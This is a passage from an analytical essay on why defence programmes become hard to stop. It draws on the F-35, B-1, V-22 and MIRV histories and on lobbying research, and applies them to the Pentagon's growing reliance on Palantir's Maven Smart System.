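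The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, reported in 2013 that the Pentagon expected to buy 289 aircraft for about $58 billion before developmental flight testing ended. It estimated the cost of reworking aircraft to fix faults found in testing at about $1.7 billion, or about 3 per cent of the purchase price. That estimate leaves out the time aircraft spent in workshops instead of with their squadrons.

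The bigger effect was that it became harder for the government to stop. With each delivery, the services moved more pilots, mechanics and bases over to the F-35, and cancelling would have left them short of aircraft until they found a replacement. Running costs also made stopping harder. If, to use invented figures, a fighter's training schools, software and repair depots cost $2 billion a year regardless of fleet size, that is $20 million per aircraft for a fleet of 100 and $2 million for a fleet of 1,000. A government that stops early keeps a small fleet that is very expensive to run per aircraft, so each new aircraft makes the next one look like better value.

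Concurrency also weakened the formal decision points. The Pentagon approved full-rate production, which is supposed to follow successful operational testing, in March 2024. Lockheed had by then delivered nearly 1,000 aircraft, so a refusal could have slowed further orders but not prevented the fleet from existing.

Officials did have some control. In 2012 the Pentagon moved 179 planned orders out of its five-year plan, reducing the number of aircraft that would need rework. The F-35's survival also does not prove that it was a bad choice, since many allied governments have bought it and no comparable Western aircraft was on sale in such numbers. The House bill for fiscal 2027 fully funds further purchases at $6.9 billion, according to Breaking Defense's *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27* (2026).

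### Sunk costs and when to carry on

People often explain such persistence by the sunk-cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing because of money already spent. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people to imagine running an aircraft company that had spent 90 per cent of a $10 million budget on a plane that radar could not detect, when a rival had just begun selling a better one. Of 48 people, 41 chose to spend the remaining $1 million. In a second group, which was not told of any earlier investment, only 10 of 60 wanted to spend $1 million on the project.

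Participants could not recover the money already spent, and the finished plane would have been equally uncompetitive in both versions. Some of the difference may reflect reasonable guesses, such as that a nearly finished project is more likely to succeed. Participants also risked nothing of their own. Even so, the difference is large, and a minister who has publicly defended a programme has an additional reason not to admit that the money was wasted.

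However, a government can be right to continue a programme, for reasons that look similar from outside. As in the replacement rule, it should ignore past spending but count what that spending bought. If a programme has cost $20 billion and needs another $5 billion to deliver something worth $8 billion, the government should finish it, even though the project as a whole will lose money. If cancelling would also trigger a $1 billion payment to the supplier, the case for finishing is stronger, because stopping would save only $4 billion.

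Officials can overspend on a system without committing the sunk cost fallacy. Suppose a system is worth $15 billion and officials approve it because they expect it to cost $10 billion. After spending the $10 billion, they learn that finishing it will take another $9 billion. That is less than $15 billion, so they continue. They then learn that they need another $8 billion, and they continue again. They end up paying $27 billion for something worth $15 billion, although each decision was right given the forecast at the time.

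Officials can fix this by using past errors to correct the next forecast. At the second decision, they know that the first estimate of $10 billion should have been at least $19 billion. If the new estimate of $9 billion is wrong by the same proportion, the true remaining cost is about $17 billion, and they should stop. Past spending is not a reason to continue, but it helps officials judge how far to trust the estimators.

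Stopping Maven is unattractive because commands would lose a working system after giving up their older tools. Sunk costs explain little, since the Pentagon planned to spend about $343 million on Mission Command Applications in fiscal 2025 and 2026 combined, and then asked for six times that total for a single year.

### Whether fast software buying avoids the problem

Fielding software before testing is finished ought to be less risky than doing the same with aircraft, because software is cheaper to alter. Mechanics have to open up every affected F-35 to fix a structural fault, whereas engineers can correct a fault in a map display once and send the update to every user. Stanley makes a similar argument for licensing software instead of owning it. The department can leave development to the supplier and "just iterate inside of that license period", he said. It can also buy fewer licences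 the following year, whereas it cannot return a fighter.

Software can be hard to fix, though. In July 2023 the Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35s because the software for their upgraded computers was not ready. It resumed deliveries a year later with a reduced version of the software. The delay came from making the code work reliably with radar, weapons and sensors. Maven also has to work with many other systems, and it keeps gaining connections to them.

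A quick correction cannot undo harm that has already happened. If an AI model mistakes one kind of vehicle for another, engineers may be able to retrain it within days, but officers may already have acted on its output. The retrained model may also make new mistakes, so someone has to test it again. An update sent to everyone at once spreads any new faults as quickly as the repairs.

Maven most resembles the F-35 in its testing. In the fiscal 2027 budget documents, officials wrote that the money would "establish rigorous testing and evaluation standards". By then the project was nine years old and Maven was already in use in a war. Commands had tried the system in exercises, and the department may have done other tests in secret. But it was still asking for money to set common standards after deciding to expand the system, and it had cut the staff of its independent test office in 2025. Stanley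 described the approvals that software needs before it can run on military networks as a bottleneck, and said the full process could take 18 months. Some of that delay is surely waste, but the approvals are also one of the few points at which somebody outside the programme can refuse the software.

Buying software this way therefore avoids much of the repair cost seen with the F-35, but the buyer still loses some freedom to stop. That loss may even be harder to notice. Auditors could report to Congress that the F-35's rework would cost $1.7 billion, by the 2013 estimate. A software programme can cover fixes in the licence price, so no comparable cost appears in the accounts while the number of users grows from hundreds to 100,000 in little more than two years.

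## Contractors, lawmakers and services with a stake in the programme

Congress can cancel a programme's funding in any year, whatever the five-year plan assumes, and a new defence secretary can ask it to. Programmes that survive usually have people ready to argue for them. Some of these arguments are disinterested, because officers who fly a bomber or plan strikes with Maven know things about it that a budget analyst does not. But those officers may also lose a command if the programme ends, just as a supplier may lose a contract or a legislator may lose a local factory. Outsiders can rarely tell whether experience or self-interest influences an advocate more.

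### How a programme acquires defenders

The firm that wins a large weapons contract chooses most of its own suppliers, so it influences how many legislators represent places where parts are made. Critics call spreading this work deliberately "political engineering". Analysts at the Project on Government Oversight (POGO) thought they saw it when the Air Force named seven suppliers of components for its newest bomber. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Jobs, Jobs, Jobs* reports that parts of the F-22 fighter came from 44 states, and that Lockheed Martin's programme manager cited the number of jobs as a reason to keep buying it. Some of the spread has nothing to do with politics, since no single town makes engines, wings and radar.

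The service that will operate the weapon has its own reasons to defend it. The US Air Force received its last B-52 bomber in 1962 and spent the next two decades trying to get a successor. The Kennedy administration cancelled the first candidate, the B-70, and in 1966 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara delayed the second. Without a successor, officers who had made their careers in bombers would see their part of the service shrink as its aircraft wore out.

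Some officers also go to work for suppliers after they retire. In the 1970s Avco, which had a subcontract potentially worth $1 billion to build the B-1 bomber's wings in Nashville, employed a retired Air Force colonel, Jack Kelly, as its Washington lobbyist. The Air Force had a serving colonel, Grant Miller, working full-time to get the bomber through Congress. Kotz's *The Chesapeake Bay Goose Hunt, the Beautiful Secretary* describes their work as parts of one campaign.

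The Center for Public Integrity (2015) reported that Northrop Grumman and its employees gave $4.6 million in campaign donations to 224 lawmakers, about $20,500 each on average, before the company won the contract for the newest bomber. The donations did not necessarily decide the award, since Boeing and Lockheed Martin, which also have large lobbying operations, lost the same competition.

### The B-1 bomber

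In June 1970 the Air Force chose North American Rockwell, later Rockwell International, to build the B-1, which was to replace the B-52 and fly into the Soviet Union at treetop height, below the reach of radar. In public the Air Force made a strategic case for the plane. In *The Pros and Cons of National Defense* (1979), Ragan, an Air Force major, lists the themes of the service's 1971 information plan: the need for manned bombers, the B-1's advantages over the B-52, the programme's progress, the equipment the plane would carry and the Soviet threat. The list does not mention jobs. In the plan, the Air Force even warned staff to avoid any "appearance to publicize the program unduly".

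The lobbying campaign that Kotz describes relied much more on jobs. By the time the programme ended, it had given work to 5,200 companies in 48 states. The campaign took shape after August 1973, when the Senate Armed Services Committee cut $100 million from the programme to show that it was dissatisfied with the management. While Congress debated the 1975 defence budget, Air Force officers and Rockwell officials met in the Pentagon and matched each legislator with the person most likely to persuade him, which they called "who's on who". Avco's lobbyist, for example, took Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee. Other legislators heard from the president of the car workers' union. The group recorded past and expected votes on tally sheets and wrote the assignments in code. Kotz argues that the officers' part in the lobbying broke a federal law against lobbying by the executive branch.

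The campaign met organized resistance. Ragan cites Senator William Proxmire's announcement of a coalition of 25 labour, church and environmental groups against the bomber, so unions were on both sides. In 1976, analysts at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, argued that the Pentagon could save up to $15 billion by building a different aircraft that fired cruise missiles from a distance. Jimmy Carter promised during that year's presidential campaign to oppose the B-1, but his predecessor, Gerald Ford, left a long-range budget with money for 244 of them.

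Carter cancelled production of the B-1 on 30 June 1977. He called it "a very expensive weapon" that the development of cruise missiles had made unnecessary, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Tale of Two Bombers* (2006), which covers the whole episode. The Air Force chief of staff, General David Jones, accepted the decision. Carter had campaigned against the plane, and four years of organized lobbying did not stop him from cancelling it.

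Carter left part of the programme running, however. The Pentagon kept flying the four prototypes in case it needed to build the bomber after all, and the Air Force continued research at a much lower level. The last test flight was in April 1981 according to 19FortyFive (2022), or in 1979 according to other accounts. The flights and research kept the design up to date and gave Rockwell a reason to retain engineers who understood it.

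By 1980 politics had moved in the bomber's favour. Iranian revolutionaries were holding American hostages, the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan, and Ronald Reagan was campaigning against Carter as weak. Congress provided money for a new long-range combat aircraft and told the Pentagon to choose one by 15 March 1981 and have it in production by 1987. That timetable favoured a plane that had already flown. The main alternative, a secret bomber designed to be nearly invisible to radar, became the B-2 and did not fly until July 1989.

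Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, spent six months deciding between the B-1 and the stealth bomber after taking office in 1981. His scientific advisers mostly preferred the stealth bomber, and he doubted that the B-1 could get through Soviet defences for long enough to justify its cost. But he also doubted that anyone could build the stealth bomber soon or at the advertised price. The Air Force chief, General Lew Allen, wanted the B-1 because the Soviet Union would notice it early. In October 1981 the administration announced that it would buy 100 B-1s and 132 stealth bombers.

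The suppliers resumed their work. Vought, a Texas company that had built the rear section of the original fuselage, won a bigger share of the new version, under what was then the largest subcontract in its history. The first revived bomber flew in October 1984, and Rockwell delivered the hundredth in May 1988. Kotz puts the cost at $28 billion, or $280 million per plane, excluding the earlier research. The Air Force had again rushed an aircraft into service before testing was complete, and the bomber suffered engine failures, fuel leaks and faulty defensive electronics. Even so, its early loss rate was lower than those of the B-47 and B-52.

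The B-1's revival is mixed evidence that a programme's defenders always win in the end. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, thought the 1977 decision was a close call but that by 1981 the case against the B-1 was clear. If he was right, the government bought the bomber after its reasons for doing so had weakened, which is part of what lock-in means. But switching costs do not explain the choice well, because the government also paid for the alternative, the stealth bomber. Reagan had made a campaign promise, and Weinberger had grounds for doubting the stealth bomber's schedule.

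The prototypes mattered more directly. If the Pentagon had stopped all work in 1977, the B-1 would have been years from production in 1981, and Allen could not have described it as the early option. Keeping the prototypes flying was a sensible hedge in case Carter was wrong about cruise missiles. But such a hedge also pays the people who want the decision reversed, and I know of no way to avoid that.

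### The V-22

The V-22 is a Marine Corps transport aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and tilts its rotors to fly like an aeroplane. Dick Cheney, defence secretary under the first President Bush, left it out of his budgets from 1989 onwards, but Congress kept funding it. POGO's *Watching the Defense Department's Waste Line* credits its survival to the Marines and their allies in Congress, who held out until Cheney and Bush changed their minds during the 1992 election campaign.

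Civilian leaders tried to stop both the B-1 and the V-22, although a service wanted each aircraft. The Air Force's leaders accepted Carter's decision, and the B-1 had to wait for another president. The Marines resisted, and they had enough support in Congress to keep the V-22 funded while the administration that tried to cancel it was still in office. A service and its supporters in Congress can together outlast a defence secretary, but a service alone can do little against him, and legislators alone may struggle to explain why they are buying something that no officer wants.

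Cheney won such a fight in 1991, when he cancelled the Navy's A-12 attack plane even though it had already cost $5 billion. Congress may have been right to save the V-22. The Marines have flown it in service since 2007, and they may have judged its usefulness better than Cheney did.

### Whether contracts buy votes

Researchers test whether legislators vote for weapons because of jobs by comparing those whose districts do defence work with those whose districts do not. The comparison can easily mislead, because the two groups may also differ in ideology. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70 per cent of members with a defence plant in their district are conservatives, against 40 per cent of members without one, and that 90 per cent of conservatives and 30 per cent of liberals support a bomber. Then 72 per cent of members with plants will vote for it and 54 per cent of the others, a gap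 of 18 points, even though having a plant changed nobody's vote.

A real effect can also be hard to detect in an average. If one plant district in ten depends heavily on its plant, and this makes its lawmaker 30 percentage points more likely to vote yes, the average effect across all plant districts is only 3 points, which a researcher could easily mistake for chance.

In *The Political Economy of Defense Contracting* (1991), the political scientist Kenneth Mayer examined previously unavailable data on subcontracts by congressional district. These data mattered because subcontracts account for most of the spread of work across districts, while the main contract usually goes to the few places where big manufacturers have plants. Mayer concluded that popular beliefs about politics and defence contracts were oversimplified and mostly wrong. Most statistical studies have likewise found little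 systematic link between the economic benefits a district receives and its member's votes on weapons.

Rebecca Thorpe, a political scientist then at the University of Washington, argued in *The American Warfare State* (2014) that these studies wrongly treated a defence plant as equally important wherever it stood. Losing a plant is a setback for a big city with many employers, but it may be a disaster for a remote area. She mapped the sites of leading defence companies, used federal procurement records to trace money down to subcontractors, and looked for places where the defence industry was large and the rest of the local economy was small.

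Thorpe had no direct measure of how diverse each district's economy was, so she used population density instead. Her vote analysis included the number of defence facilities in a district, a reversed density scale on which the most sparsely populated district scores highest, and the product of the two, which is largest in sparsely populated districts with many facilities. She compared these variables with a score from 0 to 1 for each member's support for defence spending, and ran separate versions of the analysis for controversial weapons, arms sales and defence cuts.

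Thorpe found that the most consistent supporters of military spending came disproportionately from districts that relied heavily on it. She told UW Today (2014) that allowing for local reliance had revealed strong interests among "an important subset" of members whom other scholars had missed. Her list of such districts for 2005–6 includes Alaska, with 13 defence facilities and about two people per square mile, districts held by Democrats in Alabama, Mississippi and Arkansas, and the California district of Howard "Buck" McKeon. Five years later the House Armed Services Committee, which McKeon then chaired, added $100 million to the $197 million the Air Force had requested for its new bomber.

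Mayer's and Thorpe's findings are more compatible than their conclusions suggest, because an effect that exists only in some districts can be weak on average. Thorpe uses low population density as a sign of a thin economy, but a sparsely populated district may live comfortably on oil or farming. Party also predicts votes far better than geography does. Republicans averaged 0.88 on her score and Democrats 0.41, which leaves most Republicans little room to become more supportive because of a local factory.

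Defence contracts may have influenced the parties' positions on military spending. Thorpe (2016), in *How the American military economy promotes bipartisan support for large defense budgets*, notes that Democrats in Congress supported military spending more than Republicans did in the 1950s, but that the parties had swapped positions by the 1980s. Over the same period, defence work shifted away from the Democrats' urban voters in the Midwest and Northeast and towards the South and West, where Republicans were gaining. A study of a single vote would miss such a slow change. But the South became Republican for many reasons, and defence work may account for only a small part of the swap.

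Voters' opinions are a rival explanation to local jobs for why lawmakers support weapons programmes. Bartels (1991), in *Constituency Opinion and Congressional Policy Making*, found that House votes on defence in Reagan's first year, when he revived the B-1 bomber, followed opinion in members' districts. A legislator who voted for the B-1 may have been responding to voters who feared the Soviet Union, whether or not any of them had jobs building the aircraft.

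### Where the money goes and what survives

A contractor or legislator can influence who gets the work on a weapon without affecting whether the government buys it, and much of the disagreement between studies comes from mixing up the two questions. In a chapter for *Arms, Politics, and the Economy*, edited by the economic historian Robert Higgs, Mayer himself found congressional influence among subcontractors and called contracting "politicized to a degree consistent with the popular view". The Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes the chapter in its summary of the book. Another contributor, James Lindsay, tried to explain why legislators vote for local interests on military bases but follow their ideology on weapons.

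Politics does not always appear to determine where military money goes. Rhode, Snyder and Strumpf (2017) found that a US state's industrial capacity in 1939 and its existing aircraft factories predicted its supply contracts during the Second World War well, while its importance to the 1944 presidential election predicted them weakly at best. But a government that fears losing a war has a stronger reason than usual to give the work to whoever can do it, so the finding may not hold in peacetime.

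The Higgs volume also contains evidence on contractors' political donations. The economist Frank Lichtenberg found a pattern consistent with donations raising a company's share of government contracts, with the highest returns for companies that sell without competition. The data also fit a more innocent explanation, that companies already dependent on government have more reason to donate.

Influence on votes affects a programme's survival only if it changes the result. In 1974 the House defeated an amendment to end the B-1 by 309 votes to 94. With 403 members voting, the bomber's opponents needed 202 votes and fell 108 short. Contracts could have decided the result only if they accounted for the votes of about a third of the members who voted to keep the B-1. That is possible, but it is far more than Mayer's findings suggest. In a closer contest, contracts could have changed the result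 by swaying fewer members. The decision in June 1977 was mainly Carter's, and subcontracts could not win him over.

Major Brian Davis (2014), in *Politics and Procurement*, examined three clearer cases of Congress buying what the military did not want, including the Seawolf submarine and Abrams tanks that Congress made the Army buy. He judged the official reasons, such as national security and the need to preserve skilled industry, to be hollow, and thought legislators were using procurement as an economic stimulus for their districts. He blamed the system more than the politicians. Because he chose cases in which Congress had stepped in, they do not show how often it does so.

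Thorpe makes the stronger claim that Congress did not eliminate a single weapons production line after the Soviet Union fell. Even so, the government built only 21 of the 132 stealth bombers it had planned. A programme's supporters may find it easier to keep a production line open than to keep its orders large, and a much smaller order can still leave every supplier with work to defend.

### Who defends military AI

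Defenders of an AI purchase have fewer factories to point to, because software has no parts to manufacture. Palantir's main military products, for example, need no factories. Anduril, a California company that makes autonomous drones as well as software, is an exception. It has opened factories in Mississippi and Georgia and announced others in Ohio and Rhode Island. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, a report from the Brennan Center for Justice, suggest that Anduril may be copying the older contractors' habit of spreading work across districts.

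Software firms can still hire lobbyists. Toh and Ayoub give each company's lobbying bill and defence revenue for 2025, and dividing one by the other produces a striking difference:

| Company | Defence revenue | Lobbying | Lobbying per $1 million of defence revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | $76 billion | $11.7 million | about $150 |
| RTX | $35 billion | $10.6 million | about $300 |
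| Anduril | $912 million | $1.7 million | about $1,900 |
| Palantir | $903 million | $4.4 million | about $4,900 |

Palantir spent about thirty times as much on lobbying per dollar of defence revenue as Lockheed Martin did. The comparison is rough, since Palantir also lobbies about its work for other agencies, and even a small firm needs a Washington office. Lockheed Martin spent more in total, but Palantir's spending has roughly doubled since 2020, while Lockheed Martin's has fallen slightly.

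Investors also have a great deal at stake. In February 2026 the stock market valued Palantir at $324 billion, more than four of the five largest traditional defence contractors. A price that high depends on growth, and Toh and Ayoub attribute part of it to expectations of more government revenue. Losing Maven would therefore cost shareholders much more than the contract is worth. In August 2025 a group that included Marc Andreessen, an early backer of Anduril, created Leading the Future, a campaign fund to oppose candidates who wanted to slow the use of AI. But the newsletter Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in that month's congressional elections.

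Other AI companies may defend Maven even though they would like to replace it. The drone makers Saildrone and Shield AI rely on Palantir for important components, and Anthropic has supplied its model to the military through Palantir's and Amazon's systems. Toh and Ayoub point out that the leading firms benefit even when a start-up wins the contract. These partnerships resemble subcontracting, except that the partners are spread across an industry instead of across congressional districts. A firm whose product reaches soldiers only through Maven has good reason to want it to continue, even if the firm could build a better platform.

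Maven's most important defenders are probably its more than 100,000 users, who are spread across every combatant command. The Marines' defence of the V-22 shows how effective determined users can be, even before a large fleet is in service. Maven's users have no single service behind them, but a defence secretary who wanted to withdraw the software would hear objections from all the commands at once. How hard users would fight depends on the replacement, because most care more about having a working map than about whether Palantir supplies it.

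Legislators from regions with data centres seem to have much weaker reasons to defend a military AI programme. Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon share a military cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, under which the Pentagon had awarded about $1 billion by early 2026. But their networks serve many customers from many sites, so a legislator could seldom point to a building that would close if the Pentagon dropped a particular AI system.

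A large supplier can also lose an AI contract while the programme continues. The Army began developing augmented-reality headsets with Microsoft in 2018, and in 2021 it gave the company a production contract worth up to about $22 billion. When Microsoft failed to produce an effective prototype, the Army handed the work to Anduril and kept paying for headsets.

### Executives inside the Pentagon

The newer AI firms have the advantage of regular contact with their buyers, which the "who's on who" meetings tried to create. In 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives, from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, as lieutenant colonels in its reserve to advise on its use of AI. The Army says that they take no part in its contracts. Michael Obadal, a former Anduril director, became the Army's second most senior civilian and promised to stay out of most matters affecting his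 old employer. These restrictions address direct conflicts of interest, but an adviser can still persuade the Army, perhaps rightly, that it needs more of what his industry sells.

Pentagon leaders launched the Business Operators for National Defense programme, or BOND, in February 2026 to place selected business executives inside the military's purchasing operations, where they are supposed to find bureaucratic obstacles and speed up weapons production. There is a reasonable case for this, because officials who have never run a factory may not know why missiles arrive late. But it would create a conflict of interest if executives could recommend products or services sold by their own firms or by firms they have invested in.

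On 4 August 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a one-page memo entitled "Funding Palantir". He told officials to fund up to $243.9 million of Palantir's services through 31 March 2027, and to look for ways to continue from April 2027 to the end of 2028. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon's nascent BOND program informed Feinberg's new 'Funding Palantir' memo* (2026), two sources said that the Pentagon's BOND programme had influenced the decision. The $243.9 million maximum, for less than eight months, equals about 27 per cent of Palantir's defence revenue for the whole previous fiscal year.

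Feinberg wrote that Palantir was helping the department and its main contractors understand delays in making and maintaining critical munitions, and that this was already leading to improvements. He gave no figures and did not specify which products the department would buy or which budgets would pay for them.

The main objection, which Wakeman (2026) raised in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*, is that Feinberg ordered agencies to find uses for one company's software without giving the justification the law requires for buying without competition. Purchasing normally starts from a need, but Feinberg's memo started from the supplier. A competition is also one of the few times a ministry might learn that a rival product is better, so skipping it removes evidence that could later justify a switch.

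A Pentagon official replied that the memo was "standard practice" and that the department often issued similar ones for other companies, but declined to give DefenseScoop any examples. The refusal weakens the reply without refuting it. Officials usually write the justification for an uncompeted purchase when they award the contract, so they may still produce one even though the funding memo does not include it. There may also be a good reason to choose Palantir, if its software already holds the production data and a new supplier would need months to connect to that data. In that case the department would be paying for a dependence that its earlier purchases had created. Feinberg had asked officials to plan for another 21 months of that dependence before the first eight months had shown results.

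## Doctrine, training and the reasons given for a system

Armed forces keep a system partly because of contracts and lobbying, and partly because officers come to depend on it in their work. Every armed force has a doctrine, the official account of how it fights, which its schools teach and its procedures follow. A new tool usually starts outside doctrine, as an aid to a job that people already have a settled way of doing. If it catches on, staff rewrite the procedure to suit it and instructors teach the new version. Commanders then assign fewer people to the job and stop maintaining the old equipment. After some years, many officers have never done the job any other way, and they judge a proposed replacement by how well it fits the procedure they know.

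The reasons for owning a system can change over time. The best-known example is a missile technology of the 1960s, and scholars still disagree about why it lasted.

### Multiple-warhead missiles

A multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, lets one missile attack several targets. The missile's last stage carries the warheads through space, releases one, shifts course slightly and releases the next. The United States first deployed MIRVs in 1970 on Minuteman III, a land-based missile with three warheads, and in 1971 on Poseidon, a submarine missile that could carry up to 14.

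The most familiar argument for missiles with multiple warheads was that they would get through Soviet defences. The Soviet Union was building an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system around Moscow, known in the West as Galosh, and an attacker with more warheads could use up its interceptors. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara made this case in *Life* magazine in September 1967, though he also said that smaller and more numerous warheads would suit the targets better. In 1969 John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, told a House committee that the country had to hedge against Galosh spreading to other cities.

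The ABM Treaty of 1972 tightly restricted American and Soviet missile defences, but deployment of MIRVs continued. In March 1974 Senator Stuart Symington asked Defense Secretary James Schlesinger why the United States needed MIRVs if the Soviet Union had no missile defences. Krepon's *Why MIRV?* reproduces Schlesinger's reply: "We do not." Schlesinger added that the country would not deploy MIRVs in that case, and that research on them guarded against the Soviets breaking the treaty. By then the Air Force had been deploying them for more than three years, and its MIRV-equipped force eventually reached 550 missiles.

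Schlesinger also told the committee that day that submarine missiles suited his new strategy of selective strikes and were no longer mainly for attacking cities. His guidance to war planners that year allowed for limited nuclear attacks on military targets. Engineers doubled the accuracy of Minuteman III, and by the end of the decade the Air Force had put more powerful warheads on 300 of the missiles. Henry Kissinger, who had testified in 1972 that MIRVs began as a hedge against Soviet defences, described them in his 1979 memoirs as "our counterweight to the growing Soviet numbers".

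Some of the reasons that seem to have replaced the MIRV's purpose after the treaty were older than the treaty. Milton Leitenberg's *The Origin of MIRV* quotes Foster telling the Senate in 1968 that planners in 1961 and 1962 had counted more targets than they had Minuteman missiles, and that MIRVs began as a way to cover them. A year later Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told senators that Congress had started paying for the work before anyone knew of Galosh. The National Security Archive's *Multiple Independently Targetable Reentry Vehicles (MIRVs)* summarizes a weapons laboratory's secret 1976 history, which also gives 1962 as the key year and lists a stronger first-strike capability among the expected benefits.

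Small warheads were useful even against missile silos. Leitenberg cites calculations for a 50-kiloton warhead used against a silo built to withstand a pressure of 300 pounds per square inch. If half of such warheads land within an eighth of a mile of the target, one warhead has about a 62 per cent chance of destroying the silo, and three have about a 95 per cent chance.

The armed services did not all want MIRVs at first. Greenwood (1975), in *Making the MIRV*, the standard account of the decision, wrote that outside the ballistic missile office the Air Force had to be "brought along or bought off". Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, doubted that smaller warheads would destroy their targets. Air Force staff also saw that if each missile could hit three targets, it would be harder to justify buying more. They turned to MIRVs only after losing the argument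 for more missiles, and in return the Pentagon agreed to fund a much larger warhead, the Mark 17. McNamara wanted MIRVs partly to hold down the number of missiles and partly to show that missile defence was futile because an attacker could always add warheads.

Within about a decade, the Air Force had become an advocate. In 1978 General David Jones, who had accepted the cancellation of the B-1 bomber a year earlier, said publicly that the service's need for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads, was "not a matter of debate".

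Herbert York, a former Pentagon research director, concluded in 1972 that no administrative decision could have stopped MIRVs, because several separate programmes were producing the technology. He also thought that several of the arguments for deploying them would each have been enough. Leitenberg rejected the first claim. He argued that officials had explicitly asked for this weapon, and that deploying it was a separate decision from developing it. In their early Venus probes, Soviet engineers had released a second vehicle from an orbiting spacecraft, which required roughly similar technology, yet the Soviet Union fielded its first MIRVs only in the mid-1970s.

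York's second claim holds up better. If several reasons were each sufficient, losing one should not have ended the programme, so its survival after 1972 is weak evidence of lock-in. Brendan Green and Austin Long similarly argue in the Stimson Center's *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs* that fear of the Soviet Union drove American leaders towards weapons that could destroy silos, and that domestic politics more often slowed them down.

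The argument about Soviet defences still mattered in Congress. In 1969 Laird asked for money to make Poseidon significantly more accurate, and so better at destroying silos. He withdrew the request under pressure from the Senate, and when the administration tried again in the next budget, Congress removed the funds. Legislators were funding MIRVs but would not openly fund one of the weapons' original purposes. By the time the treaty weakened the more acceptable argument about Soviet defences, both missiles were in service, and their supporters only had to defend existing weapons.

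Lock-in also requires that somebody turned down a better option, and the obvious candidate is a joint ban on MIRVs. An advisory committee under John McCloy, a veteran presidential adviser, told the Nixon administration that it could monitor a ban on further flight tests without inspectors on Soviet soil. But the United States had begun testing in 1968 and the Soviet Union had not, and each side proposed a ban that suited it. The American proposal outlawed deployment but let the United States keep producing and stockpiling MIRVs, while the Soviet one outlawed production and deployment but allowed testing. The physicist Richard Garwin recalled American officials arguing that Moscow would never give up MIRVs when the Americans had tested them and it had not. This is an example of path dependence, because the United States made a ban harder to agree on by testing first.

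Krepon thinks both governments designed these proposals to fail. William Hyland, a close aide to Kissinger, believed that Nixon and Kissinger could not have got the Pentagon to accept a MIRV ban and sharp limits on missile defence and then won Soviet agreement. The obstacles to reversal were therefore partly political, but Nixon and Kissinger also wanted the weapon. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the implications more carefully. Krepon replies in *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (Arms Control Wonk, 2016) that everyone involved knew perfectly well what would follow.

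In 1975 the United States and the Soviet Union each had about 2,200 warheads on their land-based missiles. By 1980 the American total had not changed and the Soviet total was 5,630, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* (2010). Putting several independently targeted warheads on one missile (MIRV) had also made land-based missiles more tempting to attack. An enemy that uses two warheads to destroy a silo gains little if the missile inside carries one warhead, but a great deal if it carries ten. By 1983 Kissinger was calling for multiple warheads to be eliminated.

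In January 1993 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II, which would have banned MIRVs on land-based intercontinental missiles. It never took effect, and Russia abandoned it in June 2002, the day after the United States left the ABM Treaty. The United States removed its land-based MIRVs anyway. It had deployed only 50 of the ten-warhead MX (Peacekeeper) missiles, and it withdrew the last in 2005. In 2010 the Obama administration decided to leave one warhead on each Minuteman III, and the Air Force finished removing the others in 2014. Submarine-launched missiles kept several warheads each. New START, the treaty that capped both countries' deployed warheads, expired in February 2026.

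The reversal took more than forty years, but most of the delay came from rivalry with Moscow. After the Cold War ended and leaders wanted only one warhead per missile, the Air Force could remove the extra warheads and keep the same missiles, silos and crews.

### Maven in schools and orders

The Army's schools are adopting the Maven Smart System much faster than the Air Force accepted MIRVs. In February 2026 instructors spent a week learning how to teach it, and they were to develop a standard eight-hour course for soldiers who will operate it. The Army's staff college planned to add Maven to the core curriculum for mid-career officers, and two more advanced schools would also teach it, according to the U.S. Army. A college official said that graduates should know the systems their units already use, which is sensible, since officers need to be able to use their headquarters' main software.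 But officers will carry this way of working into later posts, and some will eventually write the requirements for Maven's successor.

The Marine Corps has gone further, telling all units in June 2026 that they must use a Maven application, the Operational Data Integration Nexus (ODIN), for situation reports from 7 July. Commanders had to activate their Maven licences to comply, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of the Operational Data Integration Nexus (ODIN)* (2026). Before ODIN, each unit wrote its report as prose, and the headquarters above it combined the reports by hand. ODIN collects figures on personnel, equipment and supplies in fixed fields and adds them up automatically. The U.S. Marine Corps (2026) called this a "definitive end" to manual, document-based reporting.

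That probably saves a lot of tedious work. But headquarters announced the change while the order that governs situation reports was still being rewritten, and the old order stays in force until the Corps issues its replacement.

Users also add to the dependence. In 2025 an Army aviation unit in Iraq was copying planned flight routes by hand from its mission-planning software onto the shared map, so Sergeant Brandyn Brooks led work on a way to import the files directly into Maven (Badder 2025, *TF Cardinal Innovates with Maven*). He expected other units to benefit and planned to add features. A rival vendor would have to reproduce such shortcuts or persuade users to give them up, and a procurement office may not know they exist.

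The reasons given for Maven have also widened. The project began as a way to analyse unwatched drone video, and the Pentagon now wants its software for logistics, force readiness and budgets. As with MIRVs, some of the broader purpose was there early. According to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who set up the project, had already written two draft papers on connecting intelligence with operations. The targeting system therefore looks more like something he had wanted from the start than a new excuse for an old programme. Budgeting is harder to explain that way. The software may be useful for budgeting, but that has to be shown with evidence about budgeting, because success in choosing targets is little guide to how well it would work there.

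Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a conference in September 2026 that the organizations doing best with AI were changing how they operate instead of automating what they already did, according to Defense One. If he is right, the commands that gain most from Maven will find it hardest to leave, because they have changed their operations the most.

### Twenty people and two thousand

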